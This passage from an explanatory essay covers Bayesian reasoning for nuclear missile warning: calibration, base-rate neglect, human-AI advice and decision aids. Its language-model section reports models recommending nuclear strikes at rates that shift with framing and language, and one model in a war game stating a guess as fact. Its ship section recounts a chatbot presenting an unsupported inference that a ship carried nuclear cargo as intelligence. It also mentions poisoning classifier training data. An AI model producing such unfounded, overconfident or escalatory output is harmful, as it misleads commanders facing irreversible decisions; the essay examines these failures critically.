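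A trustworthy ratio requires a separate step called calibration, because the raw scores of most speaker recognition systems mean little on their own, as Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues point out in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*. Engineers run the system on many pairs of recordings for which they already know whether the speakers are the same. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) defines the resulting ratio as the probability of a given score when the speakers are the same, divided by its probability when they are different. Each probability is calculated within one group, so the share of same-speaker pairs in the collection does not affect the ratio. Engineers can check the finished system by testing whether it reports a ratio of 100, for example, 100 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs, as it should.

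The known pairs have to resemble the case at hand. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) requires a labelled database of speech samples similar to the ones in the trial. A system calibrated on clear telephone calls may give bad ratios for a shout recorded in a car park. In *Analysis of the ABC Classification Backends for NIST SRE24* (2025), Cumani, Silnova and colleagues examined calibration that accounts for recording conditions, since the 2024 evaluation mixed sources, languages and durations.

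Ferrer and colleagues' system also has a reject option, which lets it decline to give a ratio. A missile-warning system could use one, but a real attack would resemble the calibration data less than any earlier input had, so a system set up to be cautious might well give no figure when officers most needed one. That would still be less misleading than a made-up ratio, provided that officers did not take "no figure" to mean "no attack".

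### Calibrating without an attack

Developers can calibrate missile warning systems on decades of recordings from quiet periods and on many test launches, but they have no data from a nuclear first strike. Tests usually involve one or two missiles from familiar sites, whereas an attack might involve hundreds from submarines in unfamiliar waters, accompanied by jamming.

Simulation can fill the gap, but it can also mislead. If all the attack recordings come from a simulator and all the quiet ones from real satellites, a classifier can get a perfect test result by recognising simulated data. Its designers may see 99.9% accuracy without realising that it has learned to detect patterns in the simulated noise. Such a system might give a low score to a real attack. It might also give a very high score to the test data that entered NORAD's live computers in November 1979, because it had learned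 to detect simulated attacks.

Scores can also be badly wrong on inputs unlike anything in the training set. A classifier with two labels has to divide 100% between them, even when the input is neither a launch nor any kind of quiet sky it was trained on. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, noted that an attacker can craft false data that a neural network will misidentify "with high confidence", and can also corrupt the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing. They judged machine learning too immature then to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. The technology has improved greatly since, but a high score still does not show whether the input resembled the training data.

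Even with many quiet recordings, testing can only loosely bound the rate of rare false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is p per trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the rate after a test with no false alarms.

The first section's sensor gave a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 10,000. Showing by this method that the rate is no higher would take 30,000 days, or about 82 years, without a false alarm. Ten years without one would show only that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,200. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 1,200, and with a prior of 1 in 100,000, the posterior after an alarm could be 1.2% instead of 9%.

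The 315 million seconds in those ten years cannot be counted as separate trials, because they are not independent. An angle of sunlight that causes a false satellite reading may last for several minutes and return every year, and a software fault may stay hidden until someone installs an update. Counting days instead of seconds has the same problem, to a slightly lesser degree.

Using the observed rate directly is worse still. If there are no false alarms in n trials, the observed rate is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations* uses single best estimates of this kind and explains that they perform well with a large amount of training data. With little data, the alternative is to average over all the rates that the data allow. If every false-alarm rate seems equally likely at the start, ten years without a false alarm give an average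 rate of about 1 in 3,650 and a posterior of about 3.5%. A different starting assumption would give a different answer, so what looked like pure evidence now includes a prior about the sensor.

Errors in the detection rate matter most when the sensor stays quiet, unlike errors in the false-alarm rate, which matter most when it alarms. If the sensor actually catches 90% of attacks instead of 99%, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls only from 9,900 to 9,000, but silence cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

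### Language models and political context

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a satellite report and a summary of the political crisis in the same prompt and answer "probability of attack: 85%". That figure has no training share to divide out. Engineers train these models mainly to predict text, which presumably includes histories of false alarms and thrillers in which the attack is real. Nobody can look up what prior went into the 85%, or whether the model did any calculation.

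Evaluators can measure how much weight a model gives a satellite alarm by holding the political summary fixed, asking for a probability with and without the alarm, and dividing the odds with it by the odds without it. If the probability rises from 1% to 20%, the model has in effect given the alarm a likelihood ratio of about 25. If test data support a ratio of several thousand, that is far too low. The model's ratio should also stay about the same in the test with calm and alarming intelligence reports, unless something in the reports changes how likely the alarm itself is.

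Recent experiments with simulated nuclear crises instead measure which action a model recommends. The largest, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers. Sentences stressing that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible raised this share for three of the eight models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

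Some of that variation may be sensible. A threat to national survival is relevant to what a state should do, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot judge whether the differences between countries are appropriate. The differences between runs are harder to excuse. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options on each run and used a setting that allows some randomness. Still, an officer who asks once would not know whether he had received the usual answer.

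The language a model reasons in should not affect its advice, but for some models it made a large difference. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the English prompt but added an instruction to reason in English, the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

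Touchent's game differs greatly from missile warning because it had no uncertain evidence and its rules made launching a guaranteed win. Each figure also rests on only 30 runs. The sensitivity to language is still relevant, however. A likelihood ratio should be the same in Japanese as in English, and anyone proposing to use a language model's probability should check that it doesn't change with the language.

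Models do not lean consistently towards aggression. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four policy simulations, on subjects ranging from Taiwan to a wildfire. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about hostile opponents. They picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. These figures measure resemblance, not skill, since the students' choices were not necessarily right. The models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, which Solopova and colleagues attribute to shared training. Three chatbots that agree are therefore more like sensors running the same software than like independent sensors.

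*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to the warning problem. Three models played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Occasionally the program replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew about the change, so the opponent had to judge whether the escalation was deliberate. When a rival's words and actions did not match, one model considered deception and poor impulse control as explanations, then concluded that "we should assume the former". That assumption may be prudent in the game, but it would be a serious fault in a warning report because it presents one of two possible explanations as fact.

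Even in Payne's games, the evidence is always accurate. The opponent has escalated and only the motive is in doubt, just as the Norwegian rocket of 1995 was real but its purpose was unclear. The games never include a false alarm, such as a satellite mistaking sunlight for a missile, so they can't show how a model would weigh an unreliable sensor against an implausible attack. But Payne did make the models forecast the opponent's next move and state their confidence before choosing their own move, so we can check whether moves given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

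These four experiments are good evidence that recommendations can shift with framing and from run to run, at least in models from 2025 and early 2026. They are almost no evidence on whether language models neglect base rates, because none of them gives a model a known prior and likelihood ratio and compares its answer with Bayes' rule. A model could calculate the probability perfectly and still recommend a strike, or get it wrong by a factor of 1,000 and recommend restraint, so its recommendation doesn't show whether its arithmetic was right.

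### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report, found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN revealed the episode that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

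*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. With more help from AI, the analyst then wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

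The chatbot drew a conclusion that its material did not establish, and the formatting then removed any obvious sign of where the conclusion had come from, so the inference passed for evidence. A commander who reads that a ship is carrying nuclear components will naturally assume that somebody saw them, intercepted a message about them, or at least read about them on a manifest. The claim had no percentage that might have prompted someone to ask how the system reached it.

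The chatbot's answer was evidence of nuclear cargo only to the extent that the chatbot would give that answer more often for nuclear cargo than for harmless cargo. Suppose it performs respectably, flagging 90% of ships that carry nuclear components and wrongly flagging 1 harmless ship in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then 900. If 1 suspect ship in 100,000 carries nuclear components, a flagged ship still has less than a 1% chance of carrying them. Nobody has published the chatbot's real error rates, and quite possibly nobody had measured them.

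CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The public accounts do not include the analyst's question, which may have been leading, or show whether the chatbot expressed doubt that the second step removed. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made the finding up. But the chatbot could instead have misread an ambiguous item, perhaps because the other material concerned a war with Iran. In that case, any commander who found the report believable because of the war was counting the war twice as evidence.

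It is also unclear why the analyst did not catch the mistake. Research from early 2026, described by Defense One (2026), suggests one possible reason. In a Wharton study, people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, and a Princeton paper found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. Neither study examined this case, and the analyst may simply have been in a hurry.

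The story rests entirely on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Retellings have introduced errors. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered the problem. In CNN's account, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, the analyst had put the report together and other officials discovered the problem.

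CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no common standard for catching them. In this case officials checked the underlying intelligence only just before the planned boarding. They would not have time for such a late check with a missile, which moves much faster than a cargo ship.

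## How well do people combine a warning with a base rate?

An officer who receives the sensor evidence in a separate report has to combine it mentally with a prior. Psychologists have tested people on this kind of problem since the 1960s, and most people do badly, including doctors who interpret test results as part of their job. Their poor performance is the main psychological argument for letting a machine combine the two.

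### Ignoring the base rate

A base rate is how often something occurs in situations like the one at hand, and it is often the best prior available. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The prior odds that a man was an engineer were 5.4 times higher in the second group, so if the first group was right to say 50% about a description, the second group should have said 84%.

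One description, of a man called Dick, deliberately gave no clue to his profession. The median answer in both groups was 50%, although the only useful information was the base rate of 30% or 70%. The same people used the base rate correctly when they were told nothing at all about a man, so the uninformative description made their answers worse. An officer could make the same mistake by taking an ambiguous sensor reading to mean 50-50 odds, when such a reading should leave a tiny prior unchanged.

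In the taxi problem, another classic, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. The city's taxis are 85% blue and 15% green. A witness says the taxi was green, and tests show that he gets either colour right 80% of the time. The chance that it was green is only 41%, because there are so many blue taxis that he would mistake a blue one for green more often than he would correctly identify a green one. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, describes three earlier studies in which 147 people answered essentially this question. Their median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. In Bar-Hillel's own sample, 36% gave that figure and only about 10% came close to 41%.

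Bar-Hillel thought that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant. In one study she cites, participants read arguments for using only the base rate, only the witness or both. Half chose only the witness, even though they had read the correct argument. She also found that people use a base rate when it seems to help cause the event. A bare "1 in 100,000" may therefore influence an officer less than "they know we would retaliate", even if both imply the same prior.

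Doctors do no better on similar problems. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog (NEJM, 2011). They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, since 1,000 people would include one sick person and about 50 healthy ones who test positive. Of the 60, 11 got it right and 27 said 95%. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) put almost the same question to 553 American doctors, nurses and physician assistants in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, and the median answer was 95%.

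People who make this error are often sure of themselves. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight medical problems and asked how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly, and confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The 19 senior physicians did better than the 11 junior ones, but these groups were small.

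### Moving too little

Earlier experiments had found what looks like the opposite mistake. Ward Edwards and his colleagues used two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, putting each one back, and got eight red and four blue. The chance that this was the mostly red bag was 97%, but people typically said 70% to 80%. Edwards called this conservatism, because people revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

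Kahneman and Tversky rejected this picture of people as cautious Bayesians, writing that man is "not Bayesian at all" (quoted in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*). But the two findings are compatible, partly because the tasks differ. When two bags are equally likely, the prior odds are 1, so ignoring the prior does not change the answer and only the weak response to the evidence is visible. The taxi problem has a lopsided prior and a single striking piece of evidence, which makes neglect of the prior easy to see.

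A formula from the economist David Grether allows for both errors. It adds logarithms, as speaker-recognition systems do, but gives each one a weight:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. A person with b below 1 is conservative about the evidence, and a person with d below 1 partly neglects the prior. The same person can do both. The table applies invented weights to the alarm from the first section, with a likelihood ratio of 9,900 and a prior of 1 in 100,000.

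| Weight on the evidence (b) | Weight on the prior (d) | Judged probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 24% |

When people give too little weight to both the warning and the base rate, the errors partly cancel, which may be why people often cope in ordinary life. But the odds in missile warning are so extreme that even a modest difference between the two weights can turn a 9% chance into near certainty or near impossibility.

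### Is the neglect as general as it looks?

Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review that psychologists had exaggerated base-rate neglect. He read the evidence as showing that people usually give base rates some weight, and that the amount depends on how the experimenter sets up the problem. Kahneman and Tversky's result fits this, since the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. In *Presentation and Content* (1988), Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank repeated the engineer-lawyer problem and pointed out that the base rate matters only if the descriptions really are a random sample. When participants drew the descriptions themselves, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule.

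Koehler also questioned whether the textbook answer is the right standard outside the laboratory. Real base rates can be unreliable or out of date, and a case usually belongs to several classes with different rates. For a missile alarm, the class could be all days since 1945, all days of severe crisis, or all days on which this sensor alarmed. No nuclear missile attack has occurred in any of these classes, so past frequencies can't determine the prior probability of one. This is a good reason not to call an officer irrational for distrusting a particular base rate, but people's wrong answers to the disease problem are still errors, because that problem states the only relevant base rate.

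The answers to the more realistic questions in Morgan and colleagues' survey support Koehler's point that real judgements differ from textbook ones. These questions described ordinary patients without stating a base rate. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, respondents' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, when the evidence suggests 0.2% to 0.3%. Their median estimate after a positive mammogram was 50%, when the evidence suggests 3% to 9%.

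A machine that only combined the practitioners' prior with the test result would not have helped here. According to published evidence, a positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 13 to 33. Applying that to the practitioners' prior of 5% gives a posterior of 41% to 63%, and their answer of 50% falls within that range. Almost all of the error came from the prior. A machine that supplied the prior from medical records would have corrected it, but no such records exist for nuclear attack.

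The practitioners were much worse at using reassuring evidence. A clear mammogram should cut the odds of cancer to between a quarter and a twentieth of what they were, but the median change in their estimates was zero. An officer who reasoned this way in November 1979, when the display showed hundreds of missiles, would have given no weight to the satellites and radars that showed none.

### Counting cases instead

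In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed replacing percentages with natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of cases that reflect the base rate. This warning problem uses percentages. During a crisis, the probability of an attack on any day is 0.1%. The first sensor alarms in 99% of attacks and on 0.01% of quiet days. The second alarms in 99% of attacks and on 1% of quiet days, and the two fail independently. The first sensor has alarmed and the second is silent. How likely is an attack?

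The same problem can be stated in natural frequencies. Out of 10 million days like today, 10,000 have an attack. The first sensor alarms on 9,900 of those days, and the second stays silent on 99 of the 9,900. The other 9,990,000 days have no attack. The first sensor alarms on 999 of those, and the second stays silent on 989 of the 999. So the first sensor alarms while the second stays silent on 1,088 days, and 99 of those, or about 9%, have an attack.

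The second version needs only an addition and a division, but most people still fail at problems in this form. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) reviewed 20 years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*. Their meta-analysis found that 24% of people solved problems stated in natural frequencies, compared with 4% for probabilities, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed had converted the counts back into probabilities.

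Educated groups gain more from natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students went from 7% correct with probabilities to 45% with natural frequencies, which also helped when they had to combine two or three test results. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers went from about 20% to 39%. A diagram that splits the cases into branches helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% were correct with probabilities, 42% with frequencies and 60% with a frequency tree.

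Psychologists disagree about why presenting numbers as counts helps. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe two main camps. One camp holds that human minds evolved to handle counts of events, and the other holds that counts simply make it easier to see which group is part of which. Fenwick and colleagues argue that both miss the role of skill, since training also improves performance on problems in percentages. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that teaching 160 gynaecologists to convert probabilities into natural frequencies raised the share who solved a mammogram problem from 21% to 87%.

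Natural frequencies have a drawback for nuclear warning, because "10,000 attacks in 10 million days" looks like a count of real events when it is one person's opinion about the adversary. A display that used natural frequencies would need to make it obvious that the figure is an opinion.

### When the second opinion comes from an AI

In the classic problems, people get every number they need. An officer working with an AI adviser would have the AI's estimate and some knowledge of his own, but would not be told how the two overlap.

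Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied a similar situation in medicine. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone, with an AI's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had seen only the X-ray, so a radiologist who also had the history was in much the same position as an officer who sees the same sensor data as his AI adviser but also knows the politics. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test.

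The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its figures did not improve their average accuracy. Showing them the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. When the radiologists could see the AI's figures, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them. This made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

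To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the weighted formula to the radiologists' answers, using each radiologist's unaided view as the prior. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view a weight of 0.88, so they greatly underused the AI. In the version that fitted best, they also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, and so counted the shared evidence twice.

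Underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI, but ignoring the overlap in evidence can push a judgement the wrong way. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks disease is likely. The AI, analysing the same shadow, puts the probability at 40%. Because that is higher than the disease's base rate, she takes it as further support and raises her estimate, when the AI's lower reading of the same shadow should have led her to reduce it. Consistent with this, when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, although correct updating would have made them lower. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the same kind of loss mathematically and finds that it disappears when the person and the AI have no evidence in common.

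The experiment shows that skilled people fail to notice overlapping information, even after being told that the AI used only the X-ray. It does not test the more complex double counting described in the first section, where an officer marks down a figure that already includes his prior. Agarwal and colleagues' model removes the disease's base rate from the AI's figure before estimating the weights, so it cannot show whether radiologists counted the disease's rarity twice.

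This study also contains the best evidence for letting a machine do the combining. A simple statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's score outperformed the AI alone and 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information the AI lacked, and the formula could use it when the radiologists could not. But the researchers fitted the formula to cases with known answers, and missile warning has no attacks to fit one to. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that people may change what they report once a machine combines it. An officer who thinks the formula raises the alarm too easily could enter a lower estimate.

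People respond differently when an AI gives a verdict without a probability. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. They moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict. Participants who were already sure hardly moved when the AI agreed, but moved more than anyone else when it disagreed.

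Bayes' rule predicts the reverse if the AI's verdict is equally strong evidence each time. A verdict with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a 50% belief to 80%, but a 2% belief only to about 8%. Participants who learned how accurate the AI was showed the same pattern as those who did not. They may not have held their certainty about a stranger's age very firmly. Still, an officer on a quiet day is nearly certain that there is no attack, and a machine that reported only "attack" would contradict him in the way that shifted participants' beliefs most.

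Trust in an AI also changes with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned that it was good or stopped checking so carefully, and the falling rate alone doesn't show which. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who watched an AI succeed and fail revised their view of its accuracy at only about half the correct rate, which suggests that trust would also be slow to fall if a software update made a system worse.

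People who underweight AI advice on average can still follow it when it is wrong. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and those who were not radiologists depended on it more. Some of the drop may have occurred because the AI failed on cases that were hard for everyone. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," said Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose giving the AI and the doctor separate jobs. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude that, given how radiologists currently behave, either the AI or the radiologist should decide most cases alone.

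### From clinics to warning crews

Missile-warning crews could do better than these participants because they train for one task, follow written procedures and work in teams. Their rules also often require something easier than estimating a probability, such as checking whether a second type of sensor has detected the same attack. The improvement among gynaecologists suggests that a short course could teach crews to do the arithmetic, at least for problems like those they had practised.

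Extra time would probably not fix the error. Most of Bar-Hillel's participants got the taxi problem wrong, even though they had about four minutes per question and nearly all of them finished. A crew would have a similar amount of time, but would be under much greater stress and would not have the relevant numbers listed for them.

Crews also learn their base rates from experience. A student reads that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, while the crew at Buckley sees several launches on an ordinary shift and has never seen an attack. That experience should make the low base rate hard to ignore, but it may also lead officers who have seen thousands of harmless launches to dismiss a real attack. A radiologist who misses a clot may find out within days, whereas the crews get no feedback on whether they would miss an attack.

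Average results are a poor guide to how well an individual officer will use a warning. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Some radiologists in the hospital study rejected half the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. A hospital can tolerate this variation because many doctors read many scans, but a warning centre may depend on whoever is on duty.

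The studies suggest errors in opposite directions. After the first section's alarm, the correct probability of an attack is 9%. A person who ignored the base rate entirely would put it at 99.99%, while a person who used the radiologists' weights, 0.26 on the machine's evidence and 0.88 on his own prior, would put it at 0.04%. Weights measured on common lung conditions may not hold for such extreme odds, so the 0.04% figure is only a rough guess. A warning organisation could find out whether its own officers' estimates are too high or too low by giving them simulated alarms with stated priors and asking each for a probability.

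## Did Bayesian decision aids improve warning judgements?

If people combine evidence badly, they can judge each piece separately and let a computer combine their judgements. Edwards proposed this method for military warning and called it Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP). An expert estimates the likelihood ratio for each new report. The computer then applies Bayes' rule, and the result becomes the prior for the next report.

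The expert has to make many small judgements, because five hypotheses and 100 reports require 400 likelihood ratios, but he never has to say how likely war is. Edwards thought people could learn to judge these ratios well but were much worse at combining them, because they tended to revise their estimates too little in response to evidence.

### A simulated crisis

Edwards tested PIP in an imaginary version of 1975. Participants played duty officers in the Pentagon who had to compare five possible wars with continued peace. The wars included a joint Russian and Chinese attack on North America and a Chinese attack on Japan. The 34 participants were students who had spent about ten hours learning the history of this imaginary world and had done well in a difficult exam on it.

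The participants worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports each. The reports came from the BMEWS missile-warning radars, an intelligence service and photographic satellites. Most meant little on their own. In one report, analysts who had studied Soviet parachute factories and boot shops concluded that paratroop units had grown by about 20%.

The PIP group estimated likelihood ratios by moving levers, and the computer combined the ratios. Three other groups combined the reports in their heads. One gave the odds of each war, another its probability, and the third a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay out if the war began. Edwards meant the insurance task to resemble the way commanders already worked.

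The groups largely agreed about which scenarios pointed towards war, but PIP's odds moved much further. The table compares how far each group's odds moved, on a logarithmic scale. Its last column comes from lines that Edwards fitted to the results.

| What participants gave | Who combined the reports | Movement relative to PIP | Probability of war when PIP gave 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios (PIP) | Computer | 1 | 99% |
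| Odds of war | Participant | 0.42 | 80% |
| Probability of war | Participant | 0.39 | 82% |
| Price of insurance against war | Participant | 0.27 | 66% |

Edwards concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) also presented it as a way around people's reluctance to change their minds. But "efficient" here only means that PIP's estimates shifted further on the same evidence, so an overconfident system would have looked just as efficient. Nobody knew whether the evidence was strong enough to justify the larger shift, because the experimenters had invented the reports.

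Edwards recognised this problem and argued that if several systems eventually reach the same conclusion, the best is the one that needs the least information to do so, provided that it can revise its conclusion as easily as the others. This rule is sensible for comparing systems that are all fairly cautious, but a system that reaches conclusions too readily also needs very little information.

Multiplication also turns small biases into large ones. If an expert sets each of 60 likelihood ratios 10% too high, the final odds will be about 300 times too high. PIP may have been biased towards peace in this way. All the groups started at 5 to 1 against each war. In scenarios where the odds group ended where it had started, PIP ended at about 12 to 1 against. Edwards could not tell which group was biased.

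A smaller experiment in the same report, by his student Lawrence Phillips, is better evidence for PIP because its questions had correct answers. PIP's final odds were roughly as extreme as they should have been, with errors in both directions, and were far better than the odds people estimated themselves.

Other laboratories had mixed results. Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity Upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, ran two simulations of military threat assessment. In the first, the Bayesian calculation ranked the correct hypothesis first significantly more often than people did, but did not give it significantly higher probabilities overall. The researchers expected people to fall further behind the calculation as the data became less reliable, but this was only partly true. People in both experiments, and especially the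 second, were often more certain than the data justified. This is a problem for the main argument for PIP, because a system that makes people react more strongly to data does not help those who already overreact.

### The alarms that were left out

The simulation provides little evidence about how to judge a missile alarm. Edwards wanted inconclusive evidence, so he made the simulated BMEWS less reliable than the real one. He also removed its clearest detections, which had ruined the trial runs because participants who saw a missile heading for New York could not accept that the next intelligence report didn't mention the city's destruction.

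Their reaction was reasonable, but removing these detections meant that the experiment never tested a single dramatic alarm. Its questions also concerned wars that might begin at any time in the next 30 days. A radar that shows nothing now is very relevant to whether missiles are in the air, but almost irrelevant to whether a war will begin within 30 days. The experiment therefore mostly tested strategic warning, which is the slow work of estimating a prior.

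The reports were also deliberately unrelated, which suits a system that multiplies ratios as if the reports were independent. Edwards acknowledged this and wanted to repeat the experiment with stories that developed over time. He expected PIP to perform better again, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

### Should the judges see the answer?

In the main experiment, the PIP participants could not see the system's running conclusion. Edwards worried that if they could, they would stop judging the evidence and instead adjust their ratios until the display showed the probability they wanted.

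He tested this with 11 of the original participants and nine scenarios. Six participants could see the current probabilities change as they moved the levers, and their odds moved only 0.65 times as far as those of the five who could not. That put the six between the original PIP group and the people who had estimated the odds directly, as one would expect if they were partly working backwards from a conclusion.

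Eleven people is a very small sample, and they differed greatly from one another. One person in the group that saw the display gave large ratios far more often than anyone else. His ratings of a practice scenario also bore little relation to those he gave it in the first experiment. But the gap between the groups would have been larger without him, so he does not explain the result.

Showing the current probability of war to the people who rate the evidence can also cause a prior to be counted twice. Someone who sees a probability of 2% and thinks it sounds about right may give an alarming report a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. The computer then combines that ratio with the same 2%. Hiding the probability from the raters is easy in an experiment, but Edwards expected this to be hard to enforce in a real command centre, where everyone wants to know it.

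### Does the prior stop mattering?

Edwards thought that incoming data would soon outweigh almost any prior, and his experiment is a good test of this. The prior odds were 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each of five possible wars, which gave peace a probability of 50%. The participants therefore began each scenario believing that war was as likely as peace.

Even after 60 unusually alarming reports, the probability of war would still depend largely on the prior. Suppose a scenario's 60 reports, which took 80 to 90 minutes to go through, moved PIP from 5 to 1 against a particular war to 99 to 1 in favour. Their combined likelihood ratio would be 495. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the same reports would raise the probability of that war to only 0.5%. With a crisis prior of 1 in 1,000, they would raise it to 33%.

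Even the single alarm in the first section, which is 20 times as strong as all those reports combined, did not swamp the prior. The claim is more reasonable for a system that monitors a slow crisis through many independent sources.

### A Soviet attack on China?

The CIA tried Bayesian methods on real intelligence problems. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967) describes how the agency's Office of Current Intelligence designed a mathematical simulation of intelligence analysis in recent crises. Two years later the agency had a current case to work on, when some intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might soon attack China.

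In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes a test with six senior analysts from six CIA offices. On 30 August 1969, they estimated the probability of an attack in September. Four said between 20% and 35%, one said 40%, and one said 85%.

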